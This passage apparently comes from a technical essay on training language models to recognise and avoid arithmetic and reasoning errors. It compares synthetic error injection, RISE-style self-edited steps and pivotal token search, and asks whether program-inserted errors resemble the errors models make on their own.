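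A likely reason is that the program inserts errors at random steps, while a model makes errors at steps where it gives a wrong number high probability. Training on the same wrong digit therefore teaches something different in each context. But these models were trained by imitation to notice errors, so the result may not apply to training models to avoid errors with DPO. The match also measures how likely the program is to produce the model's mistakes, whereas the objection is about how likely the model is to make the program's mistakes.

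Xu and colleagues reply that a model editing its own solution picks its own error-prone tokens, which is plausible but uncertain. *Synthetic Error Injection* reports that language models prompted to insert errors often announced the mistake or made an unnatural one. A simple check would be to record, before training, the probability the model gives each inserted token when solving the problem normally.

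Both RISE's edited steps and the random digits of Lahlou and colleagues improved the models trained on them, so it is hard to maintain the strong form of the objection, that models learn nothing from artificial errors. These models probably learned something more general than avoiding the specific errors in their training data, perhaps to prefer numbers that follow from the previous line.

Pivotal token search largely avoids the objection, because both tokens come from the model's own continuations. But it requires answers that a program can check. Microsoft also used it only on questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.
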